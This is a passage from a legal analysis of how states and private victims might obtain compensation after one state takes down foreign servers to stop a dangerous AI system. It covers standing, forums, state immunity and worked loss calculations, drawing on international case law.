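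Article 48(2) of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lets a state that was not itself injured demand that the breach stop and that the acting state promise not to repeat it. The uninjured state can also demand reparation, but only for the injured state or the people whom the obligation protects, not for itself. The rules on nationality and local remedies do not apply to a claim based on an obligation to the international community. Another government could therefore help the patient's family if the acting state had breached such an obligation.

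In the *Wimbledon* case (1923), four states complained that Germany had refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal. One of them, Japan, had no particular interest in the voyage. The Permanent Court of International Justice let all four bring the case under a special treaty provision but awarded damages only to France.

Fernandez (2025) argues for reuniting Articles 42 and 48, because a state is injured whenever a breach violates its rights, whichever article applies. This argument could help a user state that cannot prove it was specially affected. But even an injured state can recover compensation only for damage, and most bystander governments would have none to show.

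### When the government refuses to claim or keeps the money

The bank may meet every condition and still get nothing, because its government has no duty under international law to take up the case. The government might refuse because the acting state is an ally, or because the takedown protected the government's own citizens. In *Barcelona Traction*, Canada at first intervened for the company but later stopped, which left the company's shareholders without a government both willing and entitled to claim.

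National law may limit this discretion. The South African Constitutional Court held in *Kaunda* (2004) that courts could review a refusal to protect a citizen against a gross abuse of human rights. That reasoning could help a patient's family more than a bank that lost profits.

A government can also settle for less than the victims lost. If the user state accepted €20 million for total losses of €66 million and divided it proportionally, the bank would receive about €13.6 million. International law may not require the government to pass the money on to the victims. In 1932 the House of Lords held that British civilians had no enforceable claim to a share of the reparations Germany paid after the First World War.

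The International Law Commission recommends that governments consult victims and pass the compensation on to them, minus reasonable deductions. It finds that governments generally do pay when an award covers a named person, but it did not find a settled duty to do so. Victims' rights to the money may depend on their own country's law, since some states have laws on distributing such awards. An agreement between governments can also create an enforceable right to the money, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Beaumartin v. France* (1994).

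### Who is "directly affected" under Article 27(b)

If a plea of necessity succeeds, the commentary on Article 27(b) in the United Nations collection leaves open compensation for "any State directly affected", but it does not define the phrase. The next two paragraphs use "an innocent third State" and "any affected States" instead, so the drafters probably did not intend a strict test. The state that ordered the shutdown would still insist on the word "directly".

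Much of the compensation depends on how a tribunal reads these words. Of the €24 million lost on days one to four, only the hospital's €4 million is the user state's own loss. Including the bank's costs would raise the total to €12 million, and including the bank's doubtful claim for lost profit would raise it to €24 million. The ministry's €12 million would be added to that if the files were lost while the defence applied.

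The acting state's best objection to including the bank is that diplomatic protection, as the International Law Commission defines it, covers only injury caused by an internationally wrongful act. If necessity makes the takedown lawful, there is no such act, and the user state cannot use diplomatic protection to claim the bank's loss as its own.

The user state can reply that the definition applies only to the Commission's articles on diplomatic protection and does not limit Article 27(b). It can also point out that the tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* applied Article 27 for the benefit of a private company. But that company, unlike the bank, had its own treaty rights.

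The loss also reached the bank through a provider, so the acting state could compare the bank to the shareholders in *Barcelona Traction*. The analogy is imperfect because a shareholder's loss follows from the company's loss, whereas a customer can suffer more than the provider does. The hospital lost its records as soon as the site went offline, whether or not the provider lost any money.

The most workable reading would treat a loss as direct if the takedown itself cut off the victim's service or destroyed its data, and no one else's later decision caused the loss. This test would cover the ministry's files and the hospital's extra costs. If private losses count at all, it would probably cover the bank's immediate costs too, but not the losses of a shop that could not get a loan from the bank. No tribunal has adopted this test for Article 27(b).

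Compensation from the provider would reduce the claim. If the provider paid the bank €2 million under their contract, the bank's loss would fall by €2 million and the provider would bear that amount instead. The user state could no longer claim that €2 million, though the provider's home state might try to.

| Claimant | Route | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tax ministry | User state claims in its own name | Proving that the acting state owed the user state an obligation |
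| Public hospital | User state claims in its own name | The hospital may be too independent to count as part of the state |
| Patient's family | Diplomatic protection by the patient's home state | Local remedies, unless the patient had no relevant connection with the acting state |
| Private bank | Diplomatic protection by the user state | Local remedies, or a government that declines to claim |
| Bank's foreign subsidiary | Diplomatic protection by the state where the subsidiary is incorporated | That state may have little reason to claim |
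| Cloud provider | Diplomatic protection by the home state of the company that owns the servers | The home state may be the acting state |
| Shareholders | Usually none, since the company's home state claims | *Barcelona Traction* |
| State with no injury of its own | Article 48 | It needs a collective obligation and cannot claim money for itself |

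## Choosing where to bring the claim

A user state may have a good claim and the right claimant but no court able to hear the case. An international court can decide a claim against a state only if that state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. National courts don't need that consent, but they usually have to grant foreign states immunity. The claim may therefore fail before the acting state has to defend the takedown.

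### The International Court of Justice

Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, so the user state would have to bring the bank's claim as well as its own. If the Court has jurisdiction, it can order the acting state to end a continuing breach and pay compensation. It can also issue binding interim orders, but these usually take weeks, and a nine-day outage would be over by then.

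The International Court of Justice can hear the claim only if both states have consented. They can consent by special agreement after the dispute arises, through a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. A declaration works only if both states have made one. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of states with declarations to 75, according to the American Society of International Law's newsletter, *International Law in Brief* (2026). The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them (Penny, *Compulsory in Name Only*, 2026), so a user state cannot use this route against China, France, Russia or the United States.

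Many declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice contain exceptions, called reservations, which the United Nations Treaty Collection publishes. India excludes disputes connected with armed conflict, self-defence and similar measures. *India and Pakistan May Successfully Argue Lack of the ICJ's Jurisdiction* (Arms Control Law, 2014), a blog discussion of a case about nuclear weapons, treats this "national defence" exception as a possible reason for the Court to refuse jurisdiction. In 1957 Britain excluded any question that, in its own view, affected its national security. The government replied to critics that more than 50 countries had made no declaration and so automatically kept security matters from the Court (Hansard, 1957).

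Britain's current declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice has no general exception for security. It covers disputes that arose after 1 January 1987 but excludes those with present and former members of the Commonwealth (International Court of Justice, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2017). Estonia might therefore be able to bring a claim over harm to one of its hospitals, while Kenya could not. The acting state can also rely on reservations in the user state's declaration. Norway defeated a French claim this way in *Norwegian Loans* (1957).

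A state that expects a claim can also change its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Australia had a maritime boundary dispute with East Timor and excluded such disputes from its declaration in March 2002, two months before East Timor became independent. Canada now requires six months' written notice of any case against it and, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, may add reservations with immediate effect. Canada could therefore use the notice period to exclude the claim. Penny calls this an effective withdrawal from compulsory jurisdiction. The British declaration contains both terms as well.

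A user state can't avoid this problem by suing without warning, because the Court requires that a dispute already exist when the case is filed. In 2016 it dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases over nuclear disarmament because the respondents could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their legal positions. If the acting state does not require notice, the user state should probably send a clear legal protest and file soon after the reply.

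Vermeer and Akande (2019) explain in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* that treaty clauses have given the Court jurisdiction more often than declarations have. But such a clause covers only disputes about its own treaty. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran sued the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty after American forces had destroyed several of its platforms in the Gulf. The Court found that the attacks were not justified as necessary to protect essential security interests. But it also found that they had not breached the treaty's protection of commerce between the two countries, because no relevant trade was taking place at the time, so Iran received no compensation. A user state that sued under a trade treaty might similarly prove that the takedown was excessive and still lose.

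The Court also cannot decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party to it. This principle, set out in *Monetary Gold* (1954), is another reason not to argue about what the host state did. A favourable judgment may still be hard to enforce, because the Security Council is responsible for enforcement and its permanent members can veto action. The United States vetoed such action in October 1986, after the Court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua.

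### Arbitration by agreement

Two states can also take their dispute to arbitrators they choose, and agree on the questions to be answered and the rules to be applied. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built ships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant shipping. In an 1871 treaty, Britain and the United States agreed to arbitrate and set out the standard of care that Britain should have met. The next year the tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, but refused to consider indirect losses, such as the cost of a longer war.

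The *Alabama* dispute resembles a claim against the origin state, because private companies had built the dangerous ships and the government had failed to stop them. It also shows how an agreement can settle a disputed legal rule. A user state and an acting state could agree that the tribunal will set a fair sum for the hospital and the ministry without deciding whether the takedown was lawful. The duty to pay would then come from the agreement, which would avoid the uncertainty of Article 27(b) of the ILC Articles.

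The acting state can refuse to arbitrate. It is more likely to agree if it wants the user state's help with the next dangerous AI system, or if the user state drops its sovereignty complaint in return. It may also prefer arbitration to a public hearing because the parties can keep intelligence confidential.

### Human rights courts and victims abroad

If the acting state is one of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the patient's family and the bank could apply to the European Court of Human Rights themselves after exhausting domestic remedies. The Court can award money for financial loss and for suffering. The ministry cannot apply, because it is part of a government.

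Governments can also sue each other at the European Court of Human Rights. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, describes a case that combined three Ukrainian applications with a Dutch one. Part of it concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with many Dutch passengers on board. The Netherlands was thus claiming for bystanders to a conflict between other states, as a user state would claim for third parties harmed by a shutdown abroad.

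Applicants must still show that the victim was within the acting state's jurisdiction, which here normally means on its territory. Since *Banković*, the European Court of Human Rights has had to apply this rule to computers. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two researchers living in the United States and Germany complained about British interception of their communications. The British government argued that any interference with their privacy happened where they lived. According to the Court's guide to jurisdiction, the Court rejected this argument because British agencies had searched and used the messages in the United Kingdom. It compared the messages to property, since a state interferes with property where the property is, not where its owner is.

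The comparison with property is a problem for the bank if its data was in the host state, because the interference then took place there and not in the acting state. If the acting state had instead ordered a cloud company on its own territory to close the bank's account, the bank could argue, by analogy with *Wieder*, that the interference took place inside the acting state.

The facts of a 2024 decision on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with users in 122 countries, are closer to a remote takedown. French investigators hacked the network from a server in France and copied data from handsets abroad. The Court held that these facts fell within France's jurisdiction even though some of the operation's effects were elsewhere. An acting state that remotely disables foreign servers from home has also acted on its own territory. But France collected data on its territory, whereas a takedown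 brings no data back to the acting state, so the decision does not settle whether a takedown falls within that state's jurisdiction.

Other rulings are less favourable. The Court requires control over a person rather than over the person's interests, and confirmed this in 2024 when it rejected a climate case against Portugal and 32 other states. It has also held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction merely because its sudden act abroad caused harm. According to Blackstone Chambers, the English Court of Appeal applied the same approach to a Belarusian company under British sanctions, which was outside the United Kingdom's jurisdiction because it had no place of business or assets there. A foreign bank with no British branch would face the same objection.

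The Court treats intentional killings by state agents separately, but the acting state did not intend to kill the patient.

### Whether a planned attack changes the answer

If the acting state bombed the data centre, *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021) would be an obstacle to the family's claim. The Court held there that Russia had no jurisdiction over people affected by bombing and shelling during five days of fighting, because nobody controlled the area in the chaos.

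The European Court of Human Rights reached a different result in July 2025, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held that Russia had jurisdiction over people affected by its attacks between 2014 and 2022, even in places it did not control. The attacks were extensive and strategically planned, and Russia intended them to give it authority over "areas, infrastructure" and people in Ukraine. By planning to take Ukrainian territory, Russia had assumed some responsibility for the people it harmed.

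A family could quote the word "infrastructure" and add that a takedown is planned, not chaotic. The acting state has a good answer, because the Court connected the planning to Russia's aim of taking over Ukrainian territory, whereas the acting state wants only to stop an AI system. The acting state might control one building for nine days, but it wouldn't control the user state's hospital.

The European Court of Human Rights has not abandoned its earlier approach. In *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (October 2025), it again found no jurisdiction over the five days of fighting in Georgia. It did find jurisdiction in *Case of V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan* (2026), but in that case soldiers had captured a wounded man and killed him at close range, according to SUD.UA's *The state is responsible for the actions of its servicemen* (2026). A remote takedown involves no such contact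 with the patient, so the family's claim would probably fail unless the Court extends the EncroChat reasoning.

The family might at least obtain an investigation. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that special features of the case obliged Germany to investigate deaths from an air strike that a German officer had ordered in Afghanistan. An investigation into the takedown could produce evidence for the user state's own claim.

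The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes a broader view. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, it accepted that people abroad may fall within a state's jurisdiction if that state controls the activity that harmed them. Applying this reasoning to a takedown would help the patient's family considerably, but the United States and Canada do not accept the court's jurisdiction.

### Investment tribunals

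Investment treaties cover only investments on the territory of the state that the investor sues. A foreign company that owns the data centre can therefore usually bring a claim against the host state, if that state has a treaty with the company's home state, but usually not against the acting state.

The company would have to show that the host state had breached the treaty, for example by ordering the shutdown itself or failing to take reasonable care to protect the site. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), government forces had destroyed a shrimp farm during an operation against insurgents. The tribunal awarded the Hong Kong investor $460,000 because Sri Lanka had not taken precautions that could have prevented the damage. By similar reasoning, a host state could be liable if it ignored warnings until another state intervened, but probably not if it could neither foresee nor stop a foreign cyber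 operation.

An exception applies when the acting state takes control of the territory. Several tribunals have held that Russia's investment treaty with Ukraine protected Ukrainian companies' property in Crimea, because Russia controlled the peninsula when it took the property. An acting state that disabled one building remotely for nine days would be in a very different position.

Cloud customers rarely qualify for investment arbitration. Tribunals commonly expect an investment to involve a contribution of money or assets, a certain duration and some risk. In *Global Trading v. Ukraine* (2010), a tribunal rejected claims by two American companies because their contracts to sell poultry were ordinary sales, not investments. The bank's monthly payments for computing look much the same. Its case would be stronger if it had built its own hall inside the data centre and installed its own servers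 there under a ten-year lease, but its claim would still be against the host state.

These tribunals can award lost profit, but their main attraction is enforcement. Many operate under the ICSID Convention, which obliges its members to recognise the awards. According to the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, the UK Supreme Court held in 2026 that member states cannot plead immunity when an investor asks an English court to recognise such an award. The investor may still struggle to seize state property, which has a separate immunity.

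### Suing in the acting state's own courts

Victims can avoid foreign state immunity by suing the acting state in its own courts, but judges are often reluctant to review their government's military and intelligence decisions.

The leading American case concerned a bystander's property. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which it linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied this. They sued for $50 million under the constitutional rule on taking property and lost. In another lawsuit, they eventually asked only for declarations that the government had defamed them and had violated international law by refusing to compensate them.

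In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed that case too, under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to the elected branches of government. The court could not have ruled on the owners' claims without deciding whether the attack was justified. Four of the nine judges agreed with the result but would instead have dismissed the case because the owners had no valid legal claim.

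A hospital could try to distinguish its case by accepting that the takedown was justified and asking only for compensation. That would remove much of the political question, but the hospital would still need a law entitling it to payment. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for harm by federal employees but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if officials had planned the harmful conduct in the United States.

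The Foreign Claims Act is more promising for small losses. It lets the American armed forces pay people abroad for death, injury or property damage caused by their non-combat activities. Military claims commissions decide these claims and can normally pay up to $100,000. The patient's family could apply if a military unit carried out the takedown, though the commission might classify it as combat. The act would not cover the bank's lost profit.

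In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court held in *Rahmatullah v. Ministry of Defence* (2017) that foreigners cannot claim damages for some acts of government policy abroad. If the acting state is European, suing there can help the victim challenge an unfair procedure, because the European Court of Human Rights treats a person who brings a civil claim in a state's courts as within that state's jurisdiction for the right to a fair hearing. This does not create a right to compensation.

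### Suing in the user state and the host state

The family, the hospital and the bank would probably prefer their own courts, where the judges might be more sympathetic. The acting state would plead immunity. Many countries make an exception to immunity for death, injury or property damage sufficiently connected to their territory (the territorial tort exception), and the details of this exception would largely decide the case.

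Two cases involving the spyware FinSpy show how much those details matter. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer and recorded his calls and messages. A US appeals court dismissed his claim because American law requires the entire wrongful act, as well as the injury, to occur in the United States, and the Ethiopian agents had planned the operation and sent the spyware from abroad.

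The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Two Bahraini dissidents in Britain alleged that Bahrain had hacked their computers from abroad, and that learning of it had caused them psychiatric injury. Under section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state cannot plead immunity if its act or omission in the United Kingdom killed or injured somebody, or if it damaged tangible property or caused its loss. On 27 July, the court held by three votes to two that manipulating a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain. The case can now proceed to trial, where the two men must prove their allegations, which Bahrain denies.

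The majority said that a foreign state would have no immunity if it hacked the National Health Service's computers and put them out of operation, causing patients to die. This example seems to help the patient's family, but the hacked computers are in Britain. In a takedown, the acting state manipulates servers in the host state, and the hospital's own computers only stop receiving responses.

That difference may well defeat the claim. The majority still required a causative act inside the country. It found it unsurprising that the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Kazemi* (2014), had refused to remove immunity when only the effects of acts abroad were suffered in Canada. The family could reply that the same judges called the line between an act and its effects "artificial and unprincipled" in a hacking case. Its argument would be much stronger if the acting state had sent a command to the hospital's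 own machines, for example to disconnect them from the cloud.

The two dissenting judges would have allowed immunity even for a direct hack of a British computer. According to the official summary of Lord Leggatt's opinion, he found no state practice denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside the country. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and they may prefer his view. The Blavatnik School of Government expects the ruling to receive close attention in countries with similar statutes, including Australia.

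Treaties offer claimants little help. The European Convention on State Immunity, in force among only eight states, removes immunity only if the person who caused the harm was in the country where the claim is brought at the time of the harmful act. A 2004 United Nations convention has the same requirement and has not entered into force.

The host state's courts may be a better place to sue under a law like the British one, because the takedown occurs there and section 5 doesn't expressly require the injury to occur in the same country. Bahrain argued that a similar result would be absurd, with someone living in the United States able to sue in London because a hack had used British servers. The majority rejected that criticism and added that a state whose act in another country causes injury risks being sued there.

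The British statute limits this route by excluding anything that foreign armed forces do while present in the country, so a state might have more protection from suit for a commando raid than for a hack. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice also held that customary law still gives states immunity for what their armed forces do on another state's territory during an armed conflict.

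Even where the exception applies, it does not cover most of the losses in the worked example. The bank's €45 million and the hospital's €9 million are financial losses, and the ministry's files are probably not tangible property. The exception clearly covers only the patient's death and any servers that the takedown physically damaged. The separate exception for commercial transactions would not help, because a takedown is an exercise of government power.

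### Claims commissions

When an event harms thousands of people, governments sometimes create a commission to decide all the claims, as the Security Council did after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The commission's founding agreement determines who may claim, for which losses, and where the money comes from. A commission could handle claims from a takedown that affected 40 countries better than separate lawsuits in each country could.

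The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal came out of a January 1981 bargain in which Iran released 52 American hostages and the United States agreed to return frozen Iranian assets. $1 billion of those assets went into an account to pay successful American claims, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Each government appointed three of the nine arbitrators, and those six chose the other three.

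The tribunal had jurisdiction over debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property rights. People and companies could present claims of $250,000 or more themselves, without depending on diplomatic protection, while their governments presented the smaller ones. In 1990 Iran agreed to pay a lump sum of $105 million to settle the remaining small American claims. American claimants have received more than $2 billion in all.

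A similar tribunal would suit the bank well, because it could claim directly and a fund would guarantee payment. It might serve the patient's family less well, because the 1981 agreement covered property and barred the hostages' own claims. The arrangement also depended on the United States holding billions of dollars that Iran wanted back. A small user state is unlikely to hold comparable assets belonging to the acting state.

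Governments can set up a claims commission without the consent of the state that caused the harm, as they are doing for Ukraine. Just Security (2026) reports that 34 states and the European Union signed a convention in December 2025 to create the commission, and that Greece signed three days later. The commission will be an independent body within the Council of Europe that reviews claims and decides how much compensation is due. The convention needs 25 ratifications to enter into force.

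By the end of April 2026, Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine had ratified the convention creating a claims commission for Ukraine, according to Just Security. Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* also lists ratifications by Iceland, Ireland and the European Union, and showed no date of entry into force as of August. Norway's parliament has voted unanimously to join, according to Ukrinform's *Norway ratifies Convention establishing Claims Commission for Ukraine*.

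The main weakness of the International Claims Commission for Ukraine is money. Russia has not agreed to pay, and the European Commission was still discussing a compensation fund with its partners when it signed the convention for the EU, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission signs Convention to establish the International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. The claims commission could therefore decide what Russia owes long before any victim receives it.

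Its mandate is also limited to harm in Ukraine and excludes losses the war caused in other countries. If states copied that limit after a takedown, the host state's businesses could claim but the hospital could not. User states should therefore insist on a mandate that covers people who lost service, wherever they live.

### Payment without admitting liability

The acting state may be willing to pay if it does not have to admit a breach. Such a payment is called *ex gratia*, meaning the payer presents it as voluntary. The United States made two large settlements of this kind in the 1990s, both after its armed forces hit the wrong target.

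On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf after mistaking it for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The United States expressed regret and offered to pay the families, but denied liability. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the Court ruled.

The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It did not pay for the aircraft. The settlement totaled $131.8 million, but the remaining $70 million concerned banking disputes before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. In return, Iran dropped its case.

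The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer parallel to a takedown, because China was a third state in NATO's war with Yugoslavia. On 7 May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the building, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had used the wrong location for it.

In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the three people killed and 27 injured when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and described the payment as voluntary. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy, if Congress approved the money. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China. The two governments settled these claims without asking a court to decide who had broken the law.

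The United States' settlements with China and Iran are useful precedents for the patient's family and the owner of damaged equipment. They help the bank less, because neither included a comparable payment to a business for lost profit. China also had unusual bargaining power, and an embassy has special legal protection that a rented server lacks. Iran had less influence over the United States and waited more than seven years for its settlement.

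An acting state might pay more readily for a takedown than for a mistake, because it could present the money as help for people harmed when it stopped a dangerous AI system, without admitting an error. The user state would normally have to give up legal claims in return. It should waive only its claims against the acting state and keep those against the origin state, the host state and the developer.

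### An order for trying the routes

| Forum | Who can claim | Source of its power | What it can provide | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | States | Declarations, a treaty clause or a special agreement | Orders to stop and compensation | The acting state has not consented |
| Arbitration by agreement | Usually states | The agreement | Whatever the agreement allows | The acting state refuses |
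| European Court of Human Rights | People, companies and states | The European Convention | Money for loss and suffering | The victims were outside the acting state's jurisdiction |
| Investment tribunal | Foreign investors | A treaty with the host state | Compensation, including lost profit | A cloud customer has no investment |
| Acting state's courts | Victims | National law | Damages or small statutory payments | Judges will not review security decisions, or the law excludes harm abroad |
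| User state's courts | Victims | National law and an exception to immunity | Damages for death or injury | The act took place in the host state |
| Host state's courts | Victims, including the data centre's owner | National law and an exception to immunity | Damages for death, injury or damaged equipment | Most losses are purely financial |
| Claims commission | Whoever its founding agreement names | An agreement or a Security Council resolution | Sums for many victims | No fund, or too narrow a mandate |
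| Negotiation | States, sometimes with victims | No jurisdiction needed | Voluntary payment | The user state has little influence |

No single order suits every dispute, but a user state could reasonably proceed as follows:

1. **Check for consent before making threats.** Its lawyers should read the acting state's declaration and the treaties between the two countries before a minister makes a public accusation. If the Court has jurisdiction, a careless threat could prompt the acting state to withdraw its consent.
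2. **Send a protest and propose a payment without admission of liability.** The protest establishes that a legal dispute exists, and negotiation is the only route that needs no court and could cover every loss in the example.
3. **Sue at the International Court of Justice if it has jurisdiction.** The user state should file promptly and go on negotiating. Iran obtained its settlement over Flight 655 while its case was pending.
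4. **Offer arbitration over the sum alone.** This may appeal to an acting state that accepts some responsibility but thinks the user state is asking for too much.
5. **Let private victims protect their own deadlines.** The family might sue in the host state and apply for any statutory payment in the acting state, while the data centre's owner considers a treaty claim against the host state. The European Court of Human Rights allows only four months after the final domestic decision.
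6. **Join other user states in proposing a claims commission.** Twenty governments with the same complaint have more influence than one. This should move to the start of the list if the takedown harmed thousands of people, because separate settlements could leave the poorest countries with nothing.

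## Calculating the compensation

A user state has to put a figure on its losses whether it goes to a tribunal or negotiates. Under international law, the acting state owes full reparation unless it has a valid defence towards the user state. If it does, it may owe compensation for "material loss", or nothing, because custom probably doesn't require payment after a successful plea of necessity.

### Full reparation and material loss

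Under Articles 31 and 36 of the ILC Articles, full reparation covers material and moral injury, including lost profits the claimant can establish. Article 39 reduces the sum if the victim deliberately or negligently contributed to the damage. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) says that compensation must not be punitive, so the acting state owes the same compensation for a reckless takedown as for a careful one that causes the same losses.

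Article 27(b) mentions material loss without listing what it includes. The right-hand column of the table is therefore partly inference.

| Item | Full reparation | Material loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra costs | Yes | Yes |
| Lost profit | Yes, if established | Disputed |
| Lost data | Yes | The cost of rebuilding it, but perhaps not the income it would have produced |
| Death | Lost support, medical bills and the family's distress | Perhaps lost support and medical bills, but not distress |
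| Affront to the state | An apology or a declaration, not compensation | No |

The ministry's data is hard to value because tax files have no market price. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay the replacement cost of a destroyed British warship, £700,087. By analogy, the ministry would claim the cost of rebuilding the files. Suppose this is €5 million of its €12 million loss, and the other €7 million is tax it can no longer assess. If the acting state owed compensation only for material loss, it would call the €7 million lost income and refuse to pay it. It might also argue that deleted files are not "material", but that argument is weak because Article 31 contrasts "material" damage with "moral" damage, not with damage to digital property.

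The ministry should also be careful about claiming the cost of its own staff's time. The International Law Commission's commentary, *Reparation for Injury*, notes that in the *Saiga* case Saint Vincent and the Grenadines could not recover this cost for its officials, because dealing with the arrest of a ship is part of a flag state's normal work. Overtime and outside contractors are probably safer to claim for than ordinary salaries.

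### What each assumption is worth

The totals below exclude the patient's death. They assume that the user state can prove every loss, that no deductions apply and that the acting state kept the site offline until day nine.

| Assumptions | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Every loss resulted from a breach of the user state's rights, and the acting state has no defence towards it | €66 million |
| As above, but necessity covers days one to four and custom requires payment for material loss, including lost profit | €66 million |
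| As above, but material loss excludes lost profit | €54 million |
| Necessity covers days one to four and custom requires no payment | €30 million |
| The acting state has no defence, but the bank's loss involved no breach of the user state's rights | €21 million |
| The takedown breached no right of the user state | Nothing |

The €54 million figure leaves out only the €12 million in profit that the bank lost during the emergency. It includes the ministry's €12 million, regardless of when the files were lost. The €30 million figure applies only if the acting state destroyed the files in the first four days and doing so was strictly necessary to stop the AI system. If the acting state wiped the disks on day six, or wiped them needlessly, the total rises to €42 million.

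The table treats the assumptions separately, but the bank probably has no right to rely on, and necessity is the most likely defence. If both are true, the user state's compensation for its own losses depends on the unsettled question of whether custom requires payment when a state acts out of necessity. If it doesn't, the user state receives €5 million, for the hospital's losses on days five to nine. If it does, the user state receives €21 million, which is €16 million more, and the argument about lost profit doesn't affect the amount because neither the hospital nor the ministry claims any.

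### Putting a figure on the death

The usual formula for compensating a death comes from claims over the *Lusitania*, a British liner that a German submarine sank in 1915. In 1923 the umpire of a US-German commission added three sums: what the dead person would probably have contributed to the claimant, the value of personal services such as care, and reasonable compensation for mental suffering. He then reduced the total to its present value.

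Suppose that for ten years the patient would have given the family €20,000 a year in money and €5,000 a year in care. At a discount rate of 3%, that support is worth about €213,000 today. If a tribunal added €50,000 for distress, the family would receive about €263,000, less than the bank lost in an hour and a half.

The formula makes compensation depend heavily on the victim's income. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked Uganda for only $18,913 per civilian whose death did not result from deliberate violence. It based this figure on average age, life expectancy and expected earnings. The United States paid between $150,000 and $300,000 for each Iranian killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

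The compensation also depends on the date of death. If the patient died on day seven, after the defence had ended, the family could claim for distress as well as lost support. If the patient died on day three, the family could expect at most the €213,000 under a valid plea of necessity, and only if custom requires payment.

### Proving the bank's lost profit

Tribunals award lost profits less often than costs. The Commission explains in *Reparation for Injury* that tribunals are reluctant to award compensation for speculative income and usually want a contract or a well-established history of dealings. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, the investor recovered nothing for the shrimp farm's future profits because the business was new and had no record of earnings.

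An established bank can prove its loss more easily, since it can show what it earned on ordinary days over several years. It also needs compensation only for a temporary interruption, which is easier to calculate than the value of a business that no longer exists. In the case of the *Montijo*, an American ship seized in Panama, the umpire allowed a sum for each day the owners could not use it.

Even so, €3 million a day may be too high. A customer who could not take out a loan on day three might have taken it out on day ten. If the bank recovered a third of the €27 million this way, its lost profit would be €18 million. The bank must also check that its two figures do not overlap. If it calculates lost profit before subtracting salaries and then lists the same salaries among its costs, it counts them twice.

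### Losses in earlier outages

Studies of earlier outages offer a rough check on the claimant's figures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet addresses. They were already doing this every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks before it.

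They found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they had data on. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, health records and fetal monitoring. About 58% of the disruptions they timed by scanning hospital addresses ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

A hospital can repair its own computers but cannot restart a data centre in another country, so it would be unfair for an acting state to cite these figures as evidence that a competent hospital recovers in hours, not nine days. The study is more useful as a model for gathering evidence. Scans made during an outage by researchers with no stake in the claim can show when a service disappeared and came back, but not whether doctors had a workaround. Tully and colleagues also did not measure financial losses or harm to patients.

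Most financial figures come from cyberattacks. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to use emergency procedures after a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. That is a little over $400,000 a day, well below the €1 million a day in the example. The hospital in the example may be unusually large, so its figure could still be right, but it would have to prove the difference from its own accounts.

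Such totals can overstate the losses from a takedown, as the 2017 WannaCry attack shows. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in Britain's National Health Service and £92 million in lost revenue over four days. But the British health department estimated that most of that sum came from restoring computer systems afterwards. A takedown that leaves a hospital's computers intact would not cause the same repair costs.

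### Backups and the duty to limit losses

The acting state will ask why the ministry kept its only copy of the files in one building. Most AWS customers in the Gulf resumed work after the 2026 strikes because they had backups or data elsewhere. Under Article 39, a tribunal could treat a missing backup as negligence. The negligence need not be gross, but how much it affects the sum depends on how much it contributed to the loss. If the tribunal held the ministry responsible for a third of the damage, the €12 million would fall to €8 million.

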